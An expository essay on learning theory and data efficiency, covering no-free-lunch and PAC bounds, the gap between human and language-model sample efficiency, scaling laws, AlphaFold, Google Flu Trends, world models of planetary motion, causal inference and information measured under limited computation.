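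Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, the no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to any method that learns from labelled examples and is scored only on cases that weren't among them. Averaged evenly over every possible labelling of the cases, all such methods have the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. Wolpert's best-known example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing the method that predicts them best. On this average, it does no better than choosing the method that predicts them worst.

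The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, which treats each unseen label as a fresh coin toss. Someone who has had a million tasty bowls in a row should then still give the next one a 50 percent chance of being tasty, and nobody could learn anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show that all methods work equally well in the actual world. Wolpert made no claim about practice, but held that anyone who favours a method must justify some other weighting of the possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, reasonably, that the even weighting needs a justification too.

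For every method that uses data alone, there is a world where it fails and some other method succeeds, regardless of how likely each world is. A learner therefore needs a second input, either a set of hypotheses or a prior, and theorists can prove that a method does well relative to that input. Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses a prior that makes short programs more likely than long ones.

### What an assumption is worth

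Learning theory puts a number on the value of a good assumption. Suppose a learner has a list of H hypotheses, one of which is true, and discards each one that gets an example wrong. Then this many random examples are enough:

m = (1/e) × (ln H + ln(1/d))

Here e is the error rate the learner can tolerate on new cases, d is the chance of failure it can tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds because a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction e of cases fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − e)^m. There are at most H such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is below H × (1 − e)^m. The formula gives enough examples to make this chance less than d.

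With e and d both at 1 percent, a list of 2^1000 hypotheses requires about 69,800 examples, and a list of 2^20, or about a million, requires about 1,850. After 1,850 examples, each bad hypothesis has about eight chances in a billion of surviving, and for a million of them these chances add up to just under 1 percent. Knowledge that rules out half the list saves about 69 examples, however long the list is. Going from the longer list to the shorter one cuts the data by a factor of 38, but it requires ruling out all but one in 2^980 of the hypotheses.

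These figures are guarantees, so a learner may need less data. The guarantees hold only if the examples come from the same source as the new cases, so they don't cover a program that learned to drive only in daylight and is then used at night.

A learner that wrongly assumes the truth is on its list of a million hypotheses may discover the mistake from the data. If every hypothesis is wrong on more than 1 percent of cases, 1,850 examples will eliminate them all with at least 99 percent probability. Similarly, Kepler first tried circular orbits and found that they didn't fit the observations.

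The danger is greater for a learner that attributes the mismatches to noise. It will settle on the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, and no amount of data will bring its error below that of the best hypothesis on the list. Even getting close to the best one takes much more data, because a single mistake no longer rules out a hypothesis. The standard guarantee of coming within e of the best requires (2/e²) × (ln H + ln(2/d)) examples. For a million hypotheses and the same tolerances, that is about 383,000 examples, about 200 times as many as before.

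### Knowing where to look

A reasoner that can choose its tests freely needs only about 20 to pick one hypothesis out of a million. Random examples are much less useful, because the remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about most of them.

Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest kilogram, the load at which a type of cable snaps, and knows it is between zero and 1,000 kilograms. The engineer tests one cable at 500 kilograms. If it holds, the next test is at 750, and if it snaps, the next is at 250. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough. With loads picked at random, n tests leave a gap around the breaking point that averages about 2/n of the range, so narrowing it to one kilogram takes about 2,000 tests. Once the engineer has narrowed the answer to a ten-kilogram range, the earlier results are enough to predict the outcome of 99 out of 100 random tests.

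The engineer can use repeated halving only by knowing that the cable holds at every load below some point and snaps at every load above it. For a thousand loads, there are 2^1000 possible patterns of holding and snapping, and this knowledge rules out all but about 1,000 of them. By contrast, a bridge that resonates at a particular wind speed may fail in a moderate wind but survive a stronger one, so repeated halving could miss the dangerous speed.

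In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general way to score a measurement in advance. The score is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty afterwards, which is the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity. If every breaking point from 0 to 1,000 kilograms is equally likely, a test at 500 kilograms scores one bit, one at 100 kilograms scores 0.47 bits and one at 10 kilograms scores 0.08 bits. A test at a random load scores 0.72 bits on average at first, but only about 0.007 bits once the engineer knows the breaking point to within ten kilograms.

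To score highly on Lindley's measure, a test must have an uncertain result that also reveals something about the question. A coin toss is unpredictable but reveals nothing about cables, so it scores zero. The score also depends on what the experimenter already knows. An engineer who knows that such cables snap between 700 and 800 kilograms would start at 750 and finish in seven tests, while a colleague without that knowledge would do better to start at 500.

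### People and language models

Sample efficiency measures how few observations a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many.

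Games show a similar gap. AlphaStar, a program from Google DeepMind, learned StarCraft II from about 18 years of human games followed by 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the 2026 post that gives these figures, argues that most such comparisons are unfair because the person starts with a great deal of knowledge and the program with almost none.

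The post's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the pictures in a simple platform game, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks or disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main visual cues together, people's finishing time rose from under two minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. A learning program tested on a smaller version of the game barely slowed down when the researchers hid most of these cues, because it had no prior knowledge of what ladders or spikes were for.

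It is less clear where people's knowledge comes from. One answer is evolution, but Patel objects that the human genome is 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold a trained model, which takes up several terabytes. (The genome's 3 billion letters carry two bits each, so 0.75 gigabytes is closer, which strengthens the objection.) The genome is too small for people to inherit a large store of facts, but they could still inherit assumptions, which can be short and yet eliminate nearly every hypothesis, as the engineer's did.

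Another answer is that children also learn from their senses, though the volume of sensory data probably matters little. The post suggests that a child's senses may supply as much data as a leading model's training text contains. But Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes both point out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else.

People also choose much of what they observe. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that well-chosen observations could in theory account for the whole gap, much as they did for the cable, but it finds children's actual choices unimpressive.

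Once trained, language models seem to need much less data to learn something new. A trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. On this view, training on trillions of tokens gave the model the background knowledge it needs to learn quickly. Patel answers that new skills remain expensive even for trained models. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Both observations can be true if in-context learning works mainly when the model's knowledge already nearly covers the task.

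In the comments on the post, Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then has 30 hours of practice to learn to drive. He argues that no existing algorithm could pass, or somebody would already have built a self-driving car that way. The post's author concedes that some ideas are missing, but sees a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. Even this guess allows the program hundreds of times more driving than a teenager needs. Prior knowledge probably explains a large part of the gap, though nobody has measured how much.

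### The 2022 scaling law

Size might explain some of the rest. The brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, while the largest language models have perhaps 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models do need less data to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate of how much less comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

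loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The researchers concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and about four times the data. With the same amount of computation, it scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

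*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants, because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected values, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so an infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have the last 0.08, which comes from finite data.

A developer could instead use the extra size to save data. When a model's size and data are best balanced for its computation, the last two terms are about equal, so removing the middle one lets the last double without increasing the loss. Since b is about 0.37, the last term doubles when the data is cut to about a seventh. Patel, using the 2022 constants, puts the limit at roughly a factor of ten, but both figures are far smaller than a gap of 100,000.

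The 2023 essay *Limits to Learning* interprets the formula as a compromise between rationalism and empiricism, in which N represents thinking and D represents observing. The comparison is appealing but loose, because a model can also think more without changing N, by training longer or working longer on each answer.

A more serious problem is that Hoffmann and colleagues chose a formula with separate terms for size and data, which assumes that increasing size cannot reduce the data term. They also fitted it to models that saw each piece of text only once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on small fixed collections and found that the formula fits them badly. It implies that a shortage of data harms every model equally, but in their experiments it harmed larger models more, so extra size helps least when data are scarcest.

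### More computation on the same data

Developers can use computation for more than making one model larger. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. That is about as many words as Patel's estimate for a person growing up. Under standard methods, models that were too large or were trained on the same text too many times began to memorise it, and their predictions on new text got worse.

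Two changes helped. One was using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. The other was training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited size and an unlimited number of models, the researchers estimate that the loss would fall from 3.75 to 3.17, which is like going from a choice among about 43 equally likely tokens to one among about 24. Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to reach that loss. The best combination the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as standard methods would with 3.75 times as much data.

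Some training methods help a model learn more from the same data, and part of the gain comes from better assumptions. Weight decay, for example, works like a prior that favours small parameters. Xu and colleagues added another assumption by hiding random words during training, which stops a model from relying too heavily on any one of them. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion.

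Models can learn useful assumptions even from artificial patterns. The 2026 post on the sample efficiency gap describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a model on grids that evolve by random local rules before training it on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The model learned up to 1.6 times faster than one that hadn't been trained on the grids. Starting with 160 million tokens of grids also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, presumably because the grids gave the model practice at working out hidden rules.

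Training repeatedly on the same text has more limited value. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and that the benefit then faded quickly. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, find that the benefit also shrinks as models grow. By their formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth about as much as adding fresh data four times the size of the original dataset. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it is worth only about half the size of the original dataset. They trained nothing above 600 million parameters, so the figure for Chinchilla's size is a long extrapolation.

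Kim and colleagues are more optimistic and expect their fivefold saving to persist with more data, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens. Even a tenfold saving at full scale would leave language models needing at least 10,000 times as much data as people, if the raw count of words is the right comparison.

### Who should supply the knowledge?

In the first decades of AI research, people were the obvious source of knowledge for programs. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, helped create DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that identified molecules from laboratory measurements using rules supplied by chemists. He concluded that the program owed its success much more to the chemists' knowledge than to its methods of reasoning. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), by Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, generalized this into the knowledge principle, which holds that a program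 performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, set out to write down common sense by hand in a formal language, including facts such as that people stop buying things once they die. One such rule can replace many examples. Lenat estimated in 1986 that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, after which Cyc should be able to learn much of the rest by reading. By the time he died in 2023, the project had taken well over a thousand person-years and had more than 20 million rules and facts, but Cyc had never begun to teach itself in the way he had planned.

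Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against building human knowledge into AI systems in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers kept building in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook them. Sutton thought the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

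The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied that people had merely moved their knowledge to a different place. The networks that had transformed computer vision had a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. A person had designed this assumption, so the networks didn't have to learn it. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, accepted much of Sutton's history but pointed out that it came from fields with plenty of data, such as chess, where a program can generate as many games as it needs. He argued that human knowledge has to compensate where data are scarce.

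The sample-size formula supports Welling's view. Without an assumption that halves the list of hypotheses, a learner needs 69 more examples to reach 1 percent error. That makes little difference to a program with a billion examples, but it is more than a doctor with 50 patients has. A false assumption does more harm to the program, because it keeps the error high no matter how much data is added.

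Language models don't fully support either side. Nobody wrote rules for them, and they improved with more computation, much as Sutton would have predicted, but almost everything they learn from is text in which people had already recorded their knowledge. They learned from this text without the hundreds of thousands of hand-written rules that Lenat expected a machine to need before it could learn much by reading. Companies have since gone back to paying experts for their knowledge, as Patel describes, but now collect it as worked examples and marking schemes instead of rules.

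## Can enough data stand in for understanding?

Language models learned grammar from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, an approach three Google researchers had recommended years earlier. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argue that problems involving people don't have neat solutions like F = ma. They note that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English takes more than 1,700 pages. But people produce huge amounts of text as they write, translate and search, and a program can learn from that text how they use language.

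Chris Anderson, then the editor in chief of *Wired*, had gone further the year before. In *The End of Theory* (2008), he wrote that companies like Google "don't have to settle for models at all." One of his examples was online behaviour, which a company can track and predict without knowing why people do what they do.

Data can't entirely replace knowledge, because a program needs assumptions to predict new cases from data, and what it learns is itself a form of knowledge. The dispute is over whether that knowledge has to include a theory of why the cases turn out as they do.

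### AlphaFold

The most impressive example supporting Anderson's view since he wrote has been AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Scientists know the forces involved, but simulating them is impractical even for moderately large proteins. AlphaFold instead starts from the protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where available, the known shapes of a few relatives. The related sequences provide clues to the shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve.

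*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's results in a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that nobody had yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Nobody gave AlphaFold a theory of folding, and it places hydrogen bonds well without a formula for them.

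Its designers did build in a good deal of geometry. The distances between any three points must fit together as a triangle, so the network revises its estimate for each pair of amino acids using the pairs each forms with a third. Another part of the network treats a protein the same way however it is turned or shifted, so the network doesn't have to learn every orientation separately. Late in training, the designers also penalised chemically impossible structures. Jumper and colleagues say this built-in knowledge helped the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known shapes.

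In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold and trained it repeatedly on subsets of the known protein structures to test how much data the design needs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the predicted distances between atoms match the real ones. These training runs were short. For comparison, the fully trained program scores 0.91.

| Training structures | Score |
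| --- | --- |
| All of them, about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 |
| About 2,000, from 5 percent of the fold types available for training | 0.57 |
| 15,400, built mostly from helices | 0.69 |
| 21,100, built mostly from flat sheets | 0.71 |

Cutting the data by more than 90 percent made little difference at this stage, but removing whole types of protein shape did more harm. The first version of AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 protein chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. The new design scored slightly higher after training on only 1,000 chains, though on a different set of test proteins. Its better assumptions therefore seem to have made about 99 percent of the structures unnecessary for reaching that score.

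All of these runs still used related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. One of the databases it searches for relatives covers 2.2 billion sequences.

AlphaFold may also have learned something close to a theory. A protein settles into a shape with low energy. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) show that the network can rank candidate structures by quality, which they present as evidence that it has learned an approximate formula for that energy. On their account, it uses the related sequences mainly to find the right region of possible shapes to search.

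Other tests are less encouraging. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold that Bryant and Noé retrained without any examples of proteins' alternative shapes. It correctly predicted 57 percent of the omitted shapes, mostly those that differed only modestly from the ones in its training data, but consistently failed on proteins that switch between two very different folds. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, trace some of the original program's successes with such proteins to its training data. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* examined folding rather than the finished shape, and AlphaFold's intermediate structures gave the right classification only about 61 percent of the time. The network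 seems to have learned much more about which finished shapes are plausible than about how proteins fold into them.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was close to what Anderson had in mind. It used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, one or two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common searches with the official figures, built its model from the 45 that matched best, and at first reported 97 percent accuracy.

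The official flu record contained only 1,152 data points, so some of the 50 million candidate searches could match it well by chance. If one in a million did, there would be 50 such searches, more than the total number the model used. Google's engineers found and removed some unrelated searches, including ones about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of H1N1, a new flu strain that began spreading in the spring of 2009. *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* repeats the explanation that the timing was unusual and that news coverage had changed what people searched for. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google rebuilt the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic.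 But in the winter of 2012–13 the model's estimates rose to more than double the official figure, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that it put the peak three weeks late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Google probably caused part of the problem. In 2011 its search engine began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu.

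Anderson's defenders could reply that 1,152 data points are too few to count as a deluge. That is a fair criticism of the original model, but more records from before 2011 would not have shown how people would use a search engine that didn't exist yet. The searches were still useful when combined with official figures. In a later comparison, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google's estimates, 0.31 for a projection from older CDC figures and 0.23 for a combination of the two.

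### Planets without gravity

The flu model was a simple formula fitted to a small dataset, so it is a weak test of what a large network could learn from a lot of data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded only the positions of the sun and planets, at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

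The model predicted planets' positions very well. On systems that weren't in its training data, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that a planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, the error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To test whether the network had learned anything like gravity, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it one percent of the true forces as examples, scaled so that the strongest force on each planet was 1. Correct predictions then only had to point towards the sun and weaken with the square of the distance, but the network's predictions were poor.

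A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance.

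No reasoner could have worked out all these forces from positions alone. A planet far lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass, so the path doesn't reveal the mass needed to calculate the force. But the researchers included two true forces from every test system among the examples, which is enough to make up for the missing mass.

They also gave the same examples to a much simpler method, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. For each new case, it looked up the two most similar examples and averaged their forces. The formula search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. A table of examples was enough to recover the law, provided its columns held the right quantities. The transformer had to find those quantities itself, and it could apparently predict positions without doing so.

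Networks trained on moves in the board game Othello took a similar shortcut. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to output the whole board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned roughly as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

### Getting the law back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the codes initially gave no indication that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, the codes formed only a rough map of space, which made it hard to compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added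 noise to the inputs during training, which made the network better at handling its own small errors.

What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler had done. The researchers could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Two positions reveal where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but predicting the next one also depends on how much gravity will bend the path. Without a longer history, the network has to compute this.

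The networks that fitted ellipses made better forecasts, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others. A developer who cared only about forecasts would therefore have picked a network that had not clearly learned gravity.

The result answers only part of the original challenge. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they knew to look for a force. All their simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also didn't test whether the network could use the force in a new task, as Vafa and colleagues had.

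Another way to add knowledge is to train a network on physical quantities as well as positions. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that training on angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved forecasts of later positions. But they warn that estimating a physical quantity better doesn't automatically improve a network's long-range forecasts.

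A network can sometimes learn a physical law without having the equation in its training objective. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports on a video model trained this way on computer-generated swinging lamps. The lamps it generated obeyed the correct law in cases it hadn't seen, and it made a lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing the equation predicts. The law's more complicated terms had accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared displacement in training. However, the model failed to produce the swing when given only a single starting frame.

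Good results on a task don't show whether a network has learned the underlying law. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart with a pole to keep upright. Some programs that learned from images scored well even though their internal predictions of the machine's movements were already poor a few steps ahead. Other parts of these programs had learned directly which actions earn points, and they made up for the bad predictions.

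### Pendulums on the Earth and the Moon

A pendulum shows what a theory adds to a table of cases. Suppose someone on Earth times the full swing of pendulums of four lengths:

| Length (metres) | Time for a full swing (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.42 |
| 0.75 | 1.74 |
| 1.00 | 2.01 |

Someone who needs the time for a 0.6-metre pendulum can draw a straight line between the neighbouring entries and get 1.55 seconds, which is within about half a percent of the true value. With an entry for every ten centimetres, the error in the middle of the table would be under a tenth of a percent. This method, interpolation, assumes only that pendulums of similar length behave similarly.

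Extrapolating beyond the range of the table is much riskier. Extending the line through the last two entries to four metres gives 5.2 seconds, but the true time is 4.0. A better curve would fix this, and a person could find one by trial and error with a few longer pendulums.

Any curve fitted to these pendulum timings gives the wrong answer on the Moon, where the one-metre pendulum takes 4.9 seconds instead of 2.0. The table has no column for gravity, and gravity was nearly the same for every measurement, so you couldn't learn from the table that gravity affects the timing, even if you added a million more pendulums timed in the same room.

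Measurements from around the world would help a little. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock set in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker. But gravity varies by only about half a percent over the Earth's surface. A straight line fitted to such measurements and extended to the Moon's gravity would give a period of about 2.8 seconds, which is still far too short.

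The theory gives the time of a pendulum's full swing as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth and 1.62 on the Moon. Anyone who knows the formula can use it on the Moon by changing g, without needing a new table of swing times. The Moon's value of g still has to be measured there or calculated from measurements of the Moon's mass and size.

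The formula has a limited range too, because it assumes small swings. A pendulum released from the horizontal takes 18 percent longer to swing back and forth than the formula predicts. But physicists derived the formula from general laws of motion, which also give the correction for large swings.

An ellipse is like the table in this respect. It describes the path of a planet that nothing disturbs, but an engineer can't use it to predict how firing a spacecraft's engine will change its path. Newton's laws make that prediction possible because they relate the change in motion to the force.

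### Why records may not reveal causes

Firing an engine is an intervention, and even unlimited records of what happened without interventions may not be enough to work out its effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X) for the probability of Y among cases where X happened to occur, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone makes X occur.

Suppose that half the people surveyed say they exercise, half say they are healthy, and the two answers match for 90 percent of people. Exercise might make people healthy, good health might make people exercise, or money might lead to both. All three explanations can predict exactly the same results, so even a survey of a billion people can't show which is right.

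An experiment can distinguish between the accounts. Among people randomly assigned to exercise who do so, about 90 percent will be healthy if exercise is the cause, but only 50 percent will be if it has no effect. A reasoner who considers these two possibilities equally likely gains an average of about 0.15 bits of information from one such person, more than from the entire survey.

Scientists learn early not to infer causes from correlations, but Anderson thought that enough data made this caution unnecessary. *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, called his essay a new low point for *Wired*. Google Flu Trends shows the practical danger. Both illness and news about illness make people search for flu, and the model could not separate the two causes.

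Passive records can sometimes show what causes what. Suppose whether it rains is independent of whether a garden sprinkler runs, but on days when the lawn is wet, each makes the other less likely. This pattern suggests that both cause wet lawns, provided there is no hidden cause and no effects happen to cancel out. Newton couldn't move the planets to see how distance affects the Sun's pull, but they orbit at many different distances, and little besides the Sun affects their motion much. He could also compare their motion with that of falling bodies on Earth.

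### When a table is enough

A table of recorded cases works well when new cases resemble those in it and nobody is trying to change the process that produces them. Chemists identify molecules partly by the position of each carbon atom's signal in a magnetic resonance spectrum. *The End of Theory* (2008), a post on the chemistry blog chem-bla-ics, points out that chemists can predict these positions by looking up carbon atoms with similar surroundings instead of deriving them from theory. Similar examples are everyday forecasts from machine-learned weather models and AlphaFold's predictions for natural proteins with many known relatives.

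An insurer can use a table of past records to set life insurance prices. If people who exercise live longer, it can charge them less without knowing why. A doctor who recommends exercise needs to know whether exercise itself lengthens their lives. The insurer also needs to know this once it advertises a discount for gym members, because people will then join for the discount, and the old records don't show how long those people live.

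## Can new knowledge be made by thinking alone?

A physicist who knows the general laws of motion can derive the pendulum formula without timing a pendulum. The physicist seems to learn something from the derivation, but the laws already implied the formula.

The same puzzle arises in arithmetic. In 1874 the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and guessed that nobody but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079, which a modern computer finds almost instantly. The number already determines its factors, so by the usual measures of information, finding them would have given Jevons's readers no new information.

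### The scandal of deduction

The philosopher C. D. Broad said it was the scandal of philosophy that nobody had justified induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. In the 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka added a "scandal of deduction", which was that nobody had properly explained how a valid proof can tell anyone anything new. In 1952 Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, so by this measure it adds no information.

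Hintikka's own 1962 theory of knowledge had a version of the problem. In that theory, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible situation that fits what the person knows. The theorems of arithmetic are true wherever its axioms are, so the theory implies that anyone who knows the axioms knows every theorem. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Bayesian reasoners have it too, because probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian would have been certain of Jevons's factors from the start, and no proof could change its beliefs.

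Hintikka replied that deduction lets a reasoner see more of the information in a statement, even though unlimited analysis would have revealed it anyway. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that his account covered only some proofs. It still treated all reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative, although no known method can reliably decide in a reasonable time whether a long formula of that kind can be true. Their objection suggests a better answer, that all these theories describe a reasoner with unlimited computation.

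A theory of limited reasoners has to allow for uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns odds to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, so a later proof gives it new information. The odds can be wrong, but no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a fixed amount.

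### What processing can't add

Information theory has a similar result about data, called the data processing inequality. If W is a fact about the world, X is a record that depends on it, and Y is anything a reasoner computes from X alone, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the mutual information. In the made-up example of the astronomer checking the orbit of Mars, one reading gave 0.53 bits about the orbit's shape. If an assistant copies out the reading and gets it wrong one time in ten, the copy gives only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy or a clever analysis can preserve the 0.53 bits but can't exceed them.

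The inequality holds for every reasoner, but it counts all the information in a record, including information that nobody could extract. Suppose someone encrypts a long letter with a 128-bit key. The scrambled text almost certainly determines the letter, because only one of the 2^128 possible keys will turn it into sensible English. Deciphering the letter therefore adds no information for a reasoner that can try every key, though anyone who can't would learn a great deal from reading the deciphered version.

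### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information that takes limited computation into account. It starts from a way of compressing a data set. A sender first transmits a program that predicts the data, and then the corrections that a receiver needs to recover the data exactly. The program has to run within a time limit T. Among all programs P that do, the best one minimises

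total length = |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives the data, and E is the average over the data sets the source might produce. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure an observer with that much computation can learn. The other term is the amount of information that looks random to the same observer.

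For example, a source might produce files of a million bits. A tiny program that treats every bit as a coin toss leaves about a million bits of corrections. If a 50,000-bit program uses patterns in the files to cut the corrections to 600,000 bits, the program and corrections together take 650,000 bits. If no other program within the time limit does better, the files have 50,000 bits of structure and 600,000 bits of apparent randomness.

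The amounts of randomness and structure in data both depend on the observer. A good pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. An observer that could try every seed would find only about 256 bits of information in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, an observer with realistic computing power sees almost a billion bits of randomness and almost no structure. So a fixed procedure can greatly increase the information an observer faces, though in this case almost none of the increase is structure the observer could learn.

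Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much structure each one has learned. A network's loss can be expressed as the number of bits it needs to encode each token. Suppose a network trains on 10 million tokens, and its loss averages 5 bits over the run and ends at 4. Encoding the tokens while learning takes 50 million bits, but encoding them with the finished network would take only about 40 million. The difference of 10 million bits is an estimate of the structure the network has learned. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and the curve's final level. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

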